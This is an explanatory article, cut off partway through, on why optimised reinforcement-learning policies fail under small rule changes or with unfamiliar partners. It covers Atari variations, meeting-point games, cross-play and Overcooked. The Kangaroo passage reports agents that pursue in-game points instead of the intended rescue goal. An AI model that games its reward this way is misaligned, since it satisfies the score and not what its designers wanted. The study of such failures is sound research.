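# Why optimised multi-agent policies fail when conditions change, and how populations lose their diversity

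## Policies, populations and the kinds of change they meet

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this method to programs that share an environment, as partners or opponents. These programs often score close to the maximum in the conditions they were trained in, but do badly after a modest change, such as a new rule, a moved obstacle or an unfamiliar partner. Training and selection also tend to leave a group whose members all behave in much the same way, so the group has few alternatives when conditions change.

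### What training maximises

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a program that steers a car or a player in a card game. Everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each step, the agent observes something about the environment's current *state* and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation it observes. This rule is usually a neural network.

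The *return* is the total reward over one run of the task, called an episode. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. Murphy (2024) states in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, meaning the average over all chance events in the environment and the policy.

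With several agents the setting becomes a *Markov game*. In the definition that *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives, each agent $j$ has its own actions, its own reward function $r^j$ and its own policy $\pi^j$, while the next state depends on what all the agents do at once. The expected return of agent $j$ is

$$J^j(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r^j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

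where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ the list of everyone's actions. All $n$ policies appear on the left-hand side. A policy in a Markov game therefore has no score of its own, only a score alongside particular *co-players*, the other agents in the environment.

Training always happens under some particular conditions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls each such condition a context, $c$, and lets the context fix everything about the problem except the list of available actions. The *objective*, the quantity that training maximises, is then an average over the training contexts:

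$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \sum_{c \,\in\, C_{\text{train}}} p(c)\, J(\pi, c)$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ is the set of training contexts, $p(c)$ is how often context $c$ occurs, and $J(\pi,c)$ is the policy's expected return in that context. The survey's running example is Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program. The usual protocol is to train a policy on 200 fixed levels, each with weight 1/200, and test it on the full range of levels.

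The sum does not include $J(\pi, c')$ for any level $c'$ outside the 200. Two policies with equal returns on the 200 training levels therefore have equal training scores, even if one finishes level $c'$ and the other walks into the first wall. A trained policy can still do well on $c'$, because what it learned for the training levels sometimes carries over.

Researchers often report the *generalisation gap*, which is the training score minus the score in the test contexts. The survey cautions that this gap means little without the test score, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly in training and testing and so has a gap of about zero.

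### Four kinds of shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between training and use in the rules, the rewards, the starting situations or the other agents. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by which of five parts of a single interaction step has changed. The rules, the rewards and the starting situation matter most for the present subject. The other two parts are how the agent senses the state, which changes if someone knocks the camera askew, and how a computer executes the policy, which changes if an engineer rounds the network's numbers to save memory.

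The *rules* determine which state follows from a given state and action. They change, for example, when a car trained on dry roads brakes on ice and slides further. Wibowo and colleagues changed the rules of a gridworld, a board of 30 by 30 cells on which an agent must reach a target, by making ten stationary obstacles move one cell per step. If the obstacles had moved by the same fixed rule from the start, there would have been no shift, even though the board would have looked different at every step.

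A change of *rewards* alters the scores of actions but not their consequences, as when the car gets a new destination. In the gridworld, the experimenters cut both the reward for reaching the target and the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1, and raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1. The penalty for hitting an obstacle therefore fell from 100,000 times the penalty for a move to ten times. The term *rule change* covers changes to either the rules or the rewards.

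*Starting situations* include the layout of the world when it stays fixed for an episode. Wibowo and colleagues treat the position of a wall as part of the state, so although a new wall changes where a step leads, the rule that agents cannot pass through walls stays the same. In their simpler gridworld example, the agent starts on the right side of the board instead of at the bottom.

Results vary widely even within one of these kinds of change. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark in which policies learned to drive on simulated highways. Policies trained with one method, SVEA, had a return of about 90 in training and 98 under mildly different weather and lighting, but 3.3 on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. All of these count as changes of starting situation. The training figure is approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read it off published curves, but the contrast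 between 98 and 3.3 doesn't depend on it. A claim that a policy is "robust to new layouts" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the layouts.

*Co-players* are the remaining kind: the other drivers have different habits from those in training. The 2026 taxonomy has no separate place for them, and whether they need one depends on the point of view. For agent $i$ alone, the other agents are part of the environment, and the rules it faces are

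$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi^j(a_j \mid s)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. Swap one co-player's policy and $P_i$ changes, although the rules of the game, $P$, are the same as before. To agent $i$ a new partner looks like a rule change. Seen from outside, the environment hasn't changed at all, and that is how *MetaMind* (2026) describes its tests with replaced teammates. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise list changes of partner and convention separately from changes of task and dynamics.

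It is useful to treat a change of co-players separately from a change of surroundings, because preparing a policy for new surroundings seems not to prepare it for new partners. The evidence comes from one simple cooperative foraging task in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which crossed familiar and new goal locations with familiar and new partners. Policies from *self-play*, which trains a policy together with copies of itself, failed when the goals moved. Policies trained across many environments coped with the moved goals but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When the goals and the partner changed together, those policies scored about half as much as a method that combined both kinds of variation in training.

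### Performance right after a shift, and recovery

A policy's *zero-shot robustness* is how well it performs after a shift, before any further learning. *Adaptation* is how far and how fast performance recovers through further learning or selection. People often use "robust" for both, although one can be high when the other is low.

The gridworld experiments show how much recovery can vary. Wibowo and colleagues continued training for 150 episodes after each shift and compared several standard learning algorithms, including DQN and PPO. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

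| Shift | Algorithm | Before the shift | Lowest point after | End of the 150 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles start to move | DQN | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Obstacles start to move | PPO | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| New starting side | DQN | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| New starting side | PPO | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

DQN nearly recovered from the moving obstacles but got stuck after the change of starting side, while PPO showed roughly the opposite pattern. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact figures are only modestly reliable.

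The same experiments provide almost no evidence about zero-shot robustness. Wibowo and colleagues report an immediate impact of at most 0.02 in size for every shift, but their success rate is a moving average over the preceding 50 episodes, so one episode can change it by at most 1/50, or 0.02. A policy that failed completely at the moment of the shift would show the same small drop.

Some cases fall between the two ideas, such as a policy with memory, which can observe what happens after a shift and change its behaviour while its network stays fixed. Wibowo and colleagues count this as adaptation. Hu, Hady and colleagues give it a separate level on a scale of the resources required, which runs from reusing the unchanged policy, through using context and training further, to training a new policy from scratch. Either choice works if researchers who report a recovery also report how much new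 experience it took.

Zero-shot robustness is a property of a single policy, and measuring it requires only that policy and the changed conditions. Adaptation depends on the variety available. Suppose a *population*, a set of policies that someone trains, selects or deploys together, has ten members that each score 1 before a shift and 0 after it. Selecting the best member after the shift yields 0 until mutation or exploration produces something new. If one of the ten is replaced with a policy that scores 0.9 before the shift and 0.8 after it, the population's average before the shift falls by only 0.01, and selection alone can raise it to 0.8 after the shift. However, selection before the shift tends to remove this policy because it scores lower than the others. A single learner also depends on variety, since it can only reinforce actions that it still sometimes tries.

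### The meeting-point game

Two agents must each choose one of $K$ meeting points, at the same time and without communicating. Both receive 1 if they choose the same point and 0 otherwise. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem of coordinating with strangers through a version of this game with ten levers instead of meeting points. The game derives from the economist Thomas Schelling's question about where two friends who have lost each other in New York should go to meet.

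Write $p_k$ and $q_k$ for the probabilities with which the two agents choose point $k$. Their expected return is the probability of a match:

$$J(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, q_k$$

The maximum score is 1, and the agents reach it only when both put all their probability on the same point, which they can do in $K$ ways. Each way is a *convention*, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that each work only if all parties follow them. Successful self-play always ends at one of the $K$ conventions with a training score of 1, but chance factors such as the network's random initial weights determine which one.

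*Cross-play* tests policies from separate training runs with each other. If each run settles on each of $K$ points with probability $1/K$, two runs agree with probability $K \times (1/K)^2 = 1/K$. With ten points the average cross-play score is 0.1, and with a hundred it is 0.01, although any given pair of finished policies either always meets or never does. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that is in effect the case $K = 2$, in which robots learn in self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right, and crash half the time with a robot from another run.

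The training score doesn't show any of this, because the objective puts all its weight on the context where a policy's partner is its own copy and none on the context where the partner comes from another run. A developer who looked at a thousand training curves would see every one end at 1.

The figure $1/K$ assumes that runs have no shared leaning towards a particular point. If each run settles on point $k$ with probability $r_k$, the chance that two runs agree is $\sum_k r_k^2$, which is never below $1/K$. With ten points, one of which attracts half of all runs while the other nine share the rest equally, the chance is about 0.28. People do better still in Schelling's version because the places have names and reputations. Language models do not always share such leanings, although they have read about the same places. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among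 LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which one agent can use a lamp to tell its partner whether it has seen a cat or a dog. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro assumed that a lit lamp would usually mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 assumed that it would naturally mean a dog.

In a variant of the meeting-point game, one of the ten points pays 0.9 for a match while the other nine still pay 1. Self-play that reaches its maximum never settles on the 0.9 point, so separate runs scatter over the other nine and score 1/9 on average in cross-play, about 0.11. Agents that all chose the 0.9 point would score 0.9 both with their own copies and with each other. Hu, Lerer and colleagues ran this version with 30 random seeds. Self-play reached 1.0 in training but failed entirely with partners from other runs, while agents trained not to rely on arbitrary choices among equivalent points chose the 0.9 point both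 in training and at test time. Ranking the two methods by training score would therefore favour self-play, even though its agents do worse with new partners.

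## Why maximising a fixed objective leaves a policy unprepared for small rule changes

The self-play agents in the meeting-point game failed because their training score did not include the partners they would meet later. An agent that acts alone can fail in a similar way when a rule changes slightly. Three features of training contribute to this failure. Training shapes a policy's behaviour only in the situations the policy reaches. It does not distinguish between policies that earn the same reward for different reasons. It also tends to remove any safety margin that lowers reward under the training rules.

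### Situations that training never reaches

A policy's expected return is a sum over the states it visits:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for action $a$ in that state. If the policy never reaches $s$, $d^{\pi}(s)$ is zero, and the policy could do anything in $s$ without changing its score.

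Some states are unreachable under the training rules, whatever the policy. In the Atari 2600 game Freeway, a chicken must cross a ten-lane road where the cars normally keep moving. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained policies on a version where all the cars stand still, which should make crossing trivial. DQN's score fell from 27 crossings to 0. IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of the game at once, went from 33 to 35. Neither had trained with stationary cars, so the difference came from how each network happened to generalise to them.

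Other states drop out of training because the policy improves. Once a driving policy has learned to stay on the road, it stops producing experience of getting back onto it, and later updates to the network can overwrite whatever it learned from early accidents. If ice then makes the car slide off, the policy has had little practice at getting back on.

A policy can perform worse than random in unfamiliar situations. Blüml and colleagues changed the colours in the shooting game River Raid, which altered what the agent saw but not the rules. Policies from five algorithms had scored between about 11,000 and 17,000 on the original game. With the new colours they scored between 234 and 721, while random actions scored about 1,476.

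### Equal scores for different reasons

In Atari Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. A policy can place its own paddle by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and in the normal game both methods earn nearly the same reward. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that agents can learn to follow the opponent. Researchers call this a *shortcut*, meaning a solution that works only because two things happen to go together in training.

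Neither watching the agent play nor mapping the screen areas that most influence the network reveals the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues point out that such maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. To test for the shortcut, they broke the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. In their "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so an agent that follows the ball should be barely affected.

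A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and runs from −21 to 21. With the lazy enemy, DQN fell from 19 to −15 and PPO from 18 to −15. IMPALA scored only 9 in the normal game but still scored 6 with the lazy enemy. A version of PPO that received images with everything except the objects masked out fell from 18 to 12.

If the link between paddle and ball were perfect in training, both policies would earn the same reward. Which one the agent learned would then depend on the network's initial weights, its architecture and which cue is easier to pick up. The opponent's paddle is larger than the ball, which may partly explain why the agent follows it. When the link is imperfect, following the ball earns more reward, but only slightly. Suppose the paddle misleads the agent on one return in 200. Following the ball then improves the agent's success rate by at most half a percentage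 point, a difference that noise in training can easily hide.

### Safety margins that cost reward

A policy can visit every relevant state, rely on no shortcut and still do badly after a small change. Suppose an agent can take two routes to a goal. The short route earns 6 and runs past a trap. The long route earns 4 and stays clear of it. Falling into the trap ends the episode with a total of −10. On each of three steps beside the trap, the agent slips and falls in with probability $p$, so it gets past with probability $(1-p)^3$. The expected return of the short route is

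$$6(1-p)^3 - 10\big[1-(1-p)^3\big] = 16(1-p)^3 - 10$$

The long route earns 4 at any of these slip rates. With no slipping, the short route is worth 6, so training selects it. The two routes are equal when $(1-p)^3 = 14/16$, which gives $p \approx 4.4\%$. Above that, the long route is better, because the short route's value falls to 1.66 at 10% and −1.81 at 20%.

More training at $p = 0$ would not help, because the short route is the right answer there. Adding a little slipperiness to training wouldn't help either, because at 2% the short route is still worth about 5.06. More generally, a policy that maximises reward can't keep a safety margin that lowers its reward even slightly under the training rules. It may keep a margin that doesn't lower its reward, but only by luck.

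The short route may still be the better choice, because the long route scores 2 points less in every episode without slipping. If the only alternative to $p = 0$ is $p = 10\%$, the long route has the higher expected return only when the chance of that change exceeds about 46%, or about 26% if the alternative is $p = 20\%$. A developer who thinks such changes are likely can include them in the training average, which is the idea behind training on varied environments. A developer who cares about the worst case may want the long route's safety margin even if the changes are unlikely, but then expected return in the training conditions is the wrong objective.

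### How much a small change can cost

A standard result called the *simulation lemma* limits how far a policy's value, meaning its expected discounted return, can move when the rules change. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $e$ be the largest share of probability that the change moves from some next states to others, in any state. The value $V$ of a fixed policy then satisfies

$$|V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}| \le \frac{\gamma\, e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

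With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. For $e = 0.01$ the bound is 99, so under this formula a change of one percentage point in what happens at each step could remove almost all of that value.

The formula is too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. The usual proof in effect lets the change divert a fresh 1% of the total probability at every step, so that it has diverted all of it after 100 steps. In fact a run can leave its old course only once. The share still on course after $t$ steps is at least $(1-e)^t$, or about 37% after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr derived from this a bound that nothing can improve on. For a change in the transition probabilities alone it is

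$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

which comes to about 49.75 in the example.

A world with two states reaches this limit exactly. In the first state the agent earns 1 per step, and under the old rules it stays there forever, for a value of 100. The new rules add a 1% chance per step of moving to the second state, which pays nothing and has no exit. The value becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (0.99 \times 0.99)^t = \frac{1}{1-0.9801} \approx 50.25$$

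So a 1% change can halve the value, and the loss grows with the length of the task. In the same two-state world, the 1% chance reduces the value by about 8% when $\gamma = 0.9$ and by about 91% when $\gamma = 0.999$.

The agent in this example has no choices, so training can't have caused the loss. Suppose it also had a second option that gives a reward of 0.6 per step with no risk under either set of rules, for a total value of 60. Training would still select the first option, which has a value of 100 under the old rules. After the change, that value drops to about 50, and the agent would have done better with the option it rejected. Lobel and Parr note that, in general, a policy that is optimal under the old rules falls short of the best policy under the new ones by at most twice the bound.

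### Atari games with one thing changed

These arguments show that small rule changes can hurt a policy's performance, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do. One of the broadest studies is by Blüml and colleagues, who changed Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play, because the games' source code is proprietary. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. A newer package, *JAXtari* (2026), rebuilds Atari-style games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly.

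The main comparison used 32 variations of 17 games and six algorithms that learn from the screen image: PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three variants of DQN. Each policy had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 38 days of play at normal speed. Blüml and colleagues then tested the policies without further training, for 30 episodes per game.

A lower score on a changed game might only mean that the game has become harder. To rule this out, a user study tested people on 15 of the games, with one variation each. Every participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes of recorded play, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as 134 in one passage, but in its detailed account 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, for instance of people who had stopped actively playing.

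People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The table gives scores for some of the 15 games, first on the original and then on the variation.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
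| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtracted a random policy's score from the agent's score on both the original game and the variation, then calculated the percentage change. PPO's Pong score was 38.6 points above random play on the original and 5.6 above it with the lazy enemy, a fall of 85%. By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other five algorithms did worse. IMPALA's published raw scores fell by more than half on nine of those games. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 but the random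 policy's score rose by more.

Kangaroo shows a different kind of failure from Pong. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey while monkeys get in the way. Punching monkeys earns points, and the trained agents put that ahead of the rescue. When the monkeys were removed, the agents scored nothing because they did not go to the joey either. Their objective was the game's score, and they had collected far more points than people did, but scoring well was not the same as achieving the goal the designers intended.

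*HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the same software, found that agents trained directly on modified games learned to master the changes. The algorithms can therefore learn the modified games, but policies carried over from the original games fail.

The percentage changes are an imperfect comparison between people and policies. Participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the policies stayed frozen, so the study compares human adaptation with zero-shot robustness. Participants also played the variation last, when they had the most practice. They started from low scores, so even a small improvement can be a large percentage gain. On the changed versions of Boxing and Pong, PPO played about as well as these casual players. In Breakout, IMPALA still beat them by a wide margin after losing three quarters of its score.

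Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and the team expected people to cope, so we can't use "ten out of 15" to estimate how often an arbitrary small change breaks a policy. Across the wider set of 32, IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players. That average leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of results, so it is compatible with a score of zero in Kangaroo and Frostbite, but it is still hard to reconcile with the paper's title. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating its policy may explain its relative strength, but they didn't test this.

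Some of the agents received a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Those that also expressed their policy as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, lost about 20% overall and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. An agent whose input marked only where objects were scored 96 in Boxing whether its boxer was red or not, because it had no colour to rely on. The same kind of agent still fell from 8,425 to 0 in Kangaroo and from 33 to 0 in Freeway with the cars stopped. A better input removes some shortcuts, but it doesn't change the objective or the range of training situations. Wibowo and colleagues similarly concluded that no single method was best under every kind of shift they examined.

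### Why broad robustness requires causal knowledge

The Pong policy that still works against the lazy enemy reflects the game's causal structure. The ball's path determines where the agent's paddle should be, and the opponent's paddle merely follows the ball. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general theorem along these lines in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

A *causal model* here is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Correlations alone would let someone predict the ball's height from the paddle's. A causal model also lets them predict the result of an intervention, for example that the ball will carry on as before if they hold the paddle still.

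The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a reward, or *utility*. The shifts are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone (for example, by fixing it or adding a constant), or random mixtures of them. The agent knows which shift has occurred. If it chooses optimally under every shift, then for almost all such tasks, someone who knows the utility function can use the agent's choices to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility.

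The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind, and a version of the route example shows how this works. Let the short route pay 6 on a dry day and −10 on an icy one, while the long route always pays 4. The short route is better as long as the chance of ice is below 1/8. An outsider wants to know the natural chance of ice, $x$. The outsider announces that with probability $q$ someone will ice the path, and otherwise the weather will decide. The chance of ice is now $q + (1-q)x$. If the agent switches to the long route at exactly $q = 0.05$, then

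$$0.05 + 0.95\,x = 0.125$$

and $x$ is about 7.9%. The agent never stated this number, but it could not have switched at the right point for every $q$ without information equivalent to it.

Richens and Everitt also allow for agents that make mistakes. Let $\delta$ be the agent's *regret*, the most utility it ever gives up compared with the best choice. In the example, an agent with regret of up to 0.16 may switch when the chance of ice is anywhere within one percentage point of 1/8, so the outsider's estimate of $x$ is off by at most about one point. In general, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. In simulations of 1,000 random environments, they recovered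 the causal structure from agents' choices, with more errors as the permitted regret grew.

The theorem makes the mild assumption that some shift would change the best decision. It also assumes, more restrictively, that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. This holds for a weather forecast but not for Pong or most of reinforcement learning, where actions change later states. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with every local intervention on every variable in the environment. Coping with four variations of Freeway falls far short of this and would imply at most partial causal knowledge.

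The theorem also does not imply that reward maximisation produces a causal model. If the training data fit two causal explanations equally well, further training on them cannot settle which is true. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent that maximises only immediate reward can be optimal without learning how its actions change the state. A top score on a narrow objective is therefore poor evidence that an agent has the knowledge it would need to be robust to many shifts.

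### Language models under altered rules

Large language models can also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, even though they have seen far more varied data than an Atari policy. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) kept the rules of chess but moved from familiar positions to ones without the usual structure of a game. The models played decently in the familiar positions, but chose worse moves and made more illegal ones in the unfamiliar ones.

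*SciGame* (2026) tested whether language models could work out scientific laws from observations, and replaced some of the real laws with invented ones. The models could identify many of the real laws from four observations. On one set of invented laws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of episodes when it could choose its own experiments and 9.7% when it could not. On another set, the best result under the same conditions was 1.7%. Knowledge of the real laws may have kept the models from identifying the altered ones, though invented laws may also be harder to infer from a few data points.

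In both tests the models met unfamiliar material from the start, whereas *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changed a rule partway through. Eight models made repeated decisions in settings such as finance and healthcare, each time choosing one of four actions. A hidden rule determined the best action from a few of the available measurements, and the models could test the rule on cases they made up. The change, which came without notice, replaced one of the relevant measurements with another and reversed the effect of a second. Scores are scaled so that random choice earns 0 and perfect choice earns 100.

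The six models that had clearly learned something before the rule change lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after it. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The effect looks smaller when averaged over whole episodes. Removing the rule change raised the models' average score by 6.2 points, and GPT-6 Sol scored roughly 62 with or without it. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

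Unlike the policies that failed in HackAtari, these models had not trained on the task. They learned a rule within the episode and then held on to it. Wang and colleagues also asked them to describe the rule before and after the change, and the two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the episodes where they could be compared. The models noticed a new relevant measurement more reliably than a reversed effect. The four highest scorers ranked in the same order on how well they identified what had changed, as one would expect if robustness depends on an accurate model of the environment, although eight models are too few to prove it.

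After the change, GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one of its earlier tests on average and left its description unchanged in 65.6% of episodes. An agent that no longer checks a rule gets little evidence that the rule has changed. But when Wang and colleagues forced the models to run more tests, the average score fell by 2 points. They suspect that the models tested uninformative cases, though they did not measure the quality of the tests directly.

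## Why policies fit the partners and opponents they trained with

Other players are part of each agent's environment, so a new partner or opponent can hurt a policy as much as a rule change can. A policy can come to depend on a partner's habits, much as the Pong policies depended on the opponent's paddle.

Self-play is likely to fit a policy to its training partner, because the two policies together determine which situations come up in training. If an unfamiliar policy replaces one of them, the other faces a different mix of situations from the one it was optimised for, as Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

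How much this harms performance depends partly on whether the agents are rivals. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent picks a move worth 3 against that opponent, but gets 7 because the actual opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent relies on its partner to reach a reward of 8, but gets 1 because the partner makes a mistake. More generally, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy that is optimal against the strongest opponent is guaranteed at least the same score against a weaker one. Even an optimal cooperative policy has no such guarantee with a weaker partner. Trained competitive policies are seldom optimal in this sense, so unusual opponents can still beat them.

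### How a pair settles on a convention

In the meeting-point game with two points, let $q$ be the probability that the partner chooses the first. Going to the first point earns $q$ on average and going to the second earns $1-q$, so the first is better by $2q-1$. At the start both agents choose at random, so $q$ is 0.5 and neither point is better.

Suppose that a few lucky matches lead both agents to go to the first point 52% of the time. The first point is now better by 0.04, so each agent shifts a little further towards it, which makes it better still for the other. When both go there 90% of the time, the advantage is 0.8. This continues until both agents go to the first point almost every time. A few lucky matches at the second point would have led them there instead.

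Exploration doesn't undo this. Suppose each agent still tries the second point in 1% of rounds. Its partner is there only 1% of the time, so going there earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.99 at the usual point. Both agents try the second point in only one round in 10,000. Neither gains by switching alone, even though they would lose nothing by meeting at the second point instead.

A slightly larger game shows what self-play passes over. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give each of two agents three actions, with a shared reward that depends on the row one agent chooses and the column the other chooses:

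$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The best self-play score is 2, which a pair reaches if both agents always take the first action or both always take the second. When two such policies from separate runs are paired, they score 2 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 0. The third action earns 1 with any partner.

If the partner takes the first action with probability $p$ and otherwise the second, the first action has an expected payoff of $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p-2$. This exceeds the safe action's payoff of 1 only when $p$ is above 3/4, so an agent should follow a convention only if it is more than 75% sure that its partner follows the same one. In self-play the partner soon follows the convention more than 75% of the time, and from then on the safe action earns less than the convention, by up to one point.

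### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, made the first systematic measurement of how much policies depend on the co-players they trained with. They repeated an experiment several times and changed only the random seed. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then tested every player 1 with every player 2 and entered the average total reward of each pairing in a square table. The diagonal of the table contains the pairs that trained together, and all the other entries are pairs of strangers. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

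$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

Lanctot and colleagues named the effect *joint-policy correlation*. They found it in a game of laser tag, where players see only part of the map and score by hitting each other with a beam. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together scored an average of 30.44, while pairs that had not scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, the reported losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. (The averages printed for the middle map imply 60.7%, so one of the printed figures is probably slightly off.) The loss was only 0.3% in an apple-collecting game and 2.2% in a game where both players had to reach a destination, presumably because those players hardly needed to react to each other.

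These results come from small gridworlds and the learning algorithms of 2017, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. The laser-tag figures are also hard to interpret because they add up both players' points. A low total means that the players tagged each other less often, which could partly reflect better evasion. Researchers still use the method, though they usually call the table a cross-play matrix. Lanctot and colleagues also found that training against mixtures of other policies cut the three laser-tag losses to between 5.5% and 15%.

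### Overcooked with human partners

Cooperation with people is a harder test, since people don't come from another run of the same program. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate for a reward of 20. They trained separate policies for each of five kitchens, some in self-play and others in a small population whose members practised with one another.

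The team also recorded people playing in pairs and trained neural networks to imitate them. The self-play and population policies did far worse with one of these networks than with their usual partners. A policy trained with another such network, built from separate recordings, did much better with that partner.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent throughout. The policy trained with imitations of people beat the other two kinds in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the imitation networks could not do.

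In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. If their human partner filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if traffic would go one way round for a given part of the task. They kept colliding with anyone who came the other way until that person gave in.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitation networks behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so practice with them may have helped simply by exposing a policy to more situations, whether or not the networks resembled people. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning algorithm that can act from any state also did badly with imitated people. But they didn't rule it out, and later work has supported it more than they expected.

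### Hanabi and Other-Play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colour or rank and try to build five coloured stacks in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Three misplayed cards end the game. Hints are limited, so good players use conventions, which give each hint a meaning beyond the literal colour or rank.

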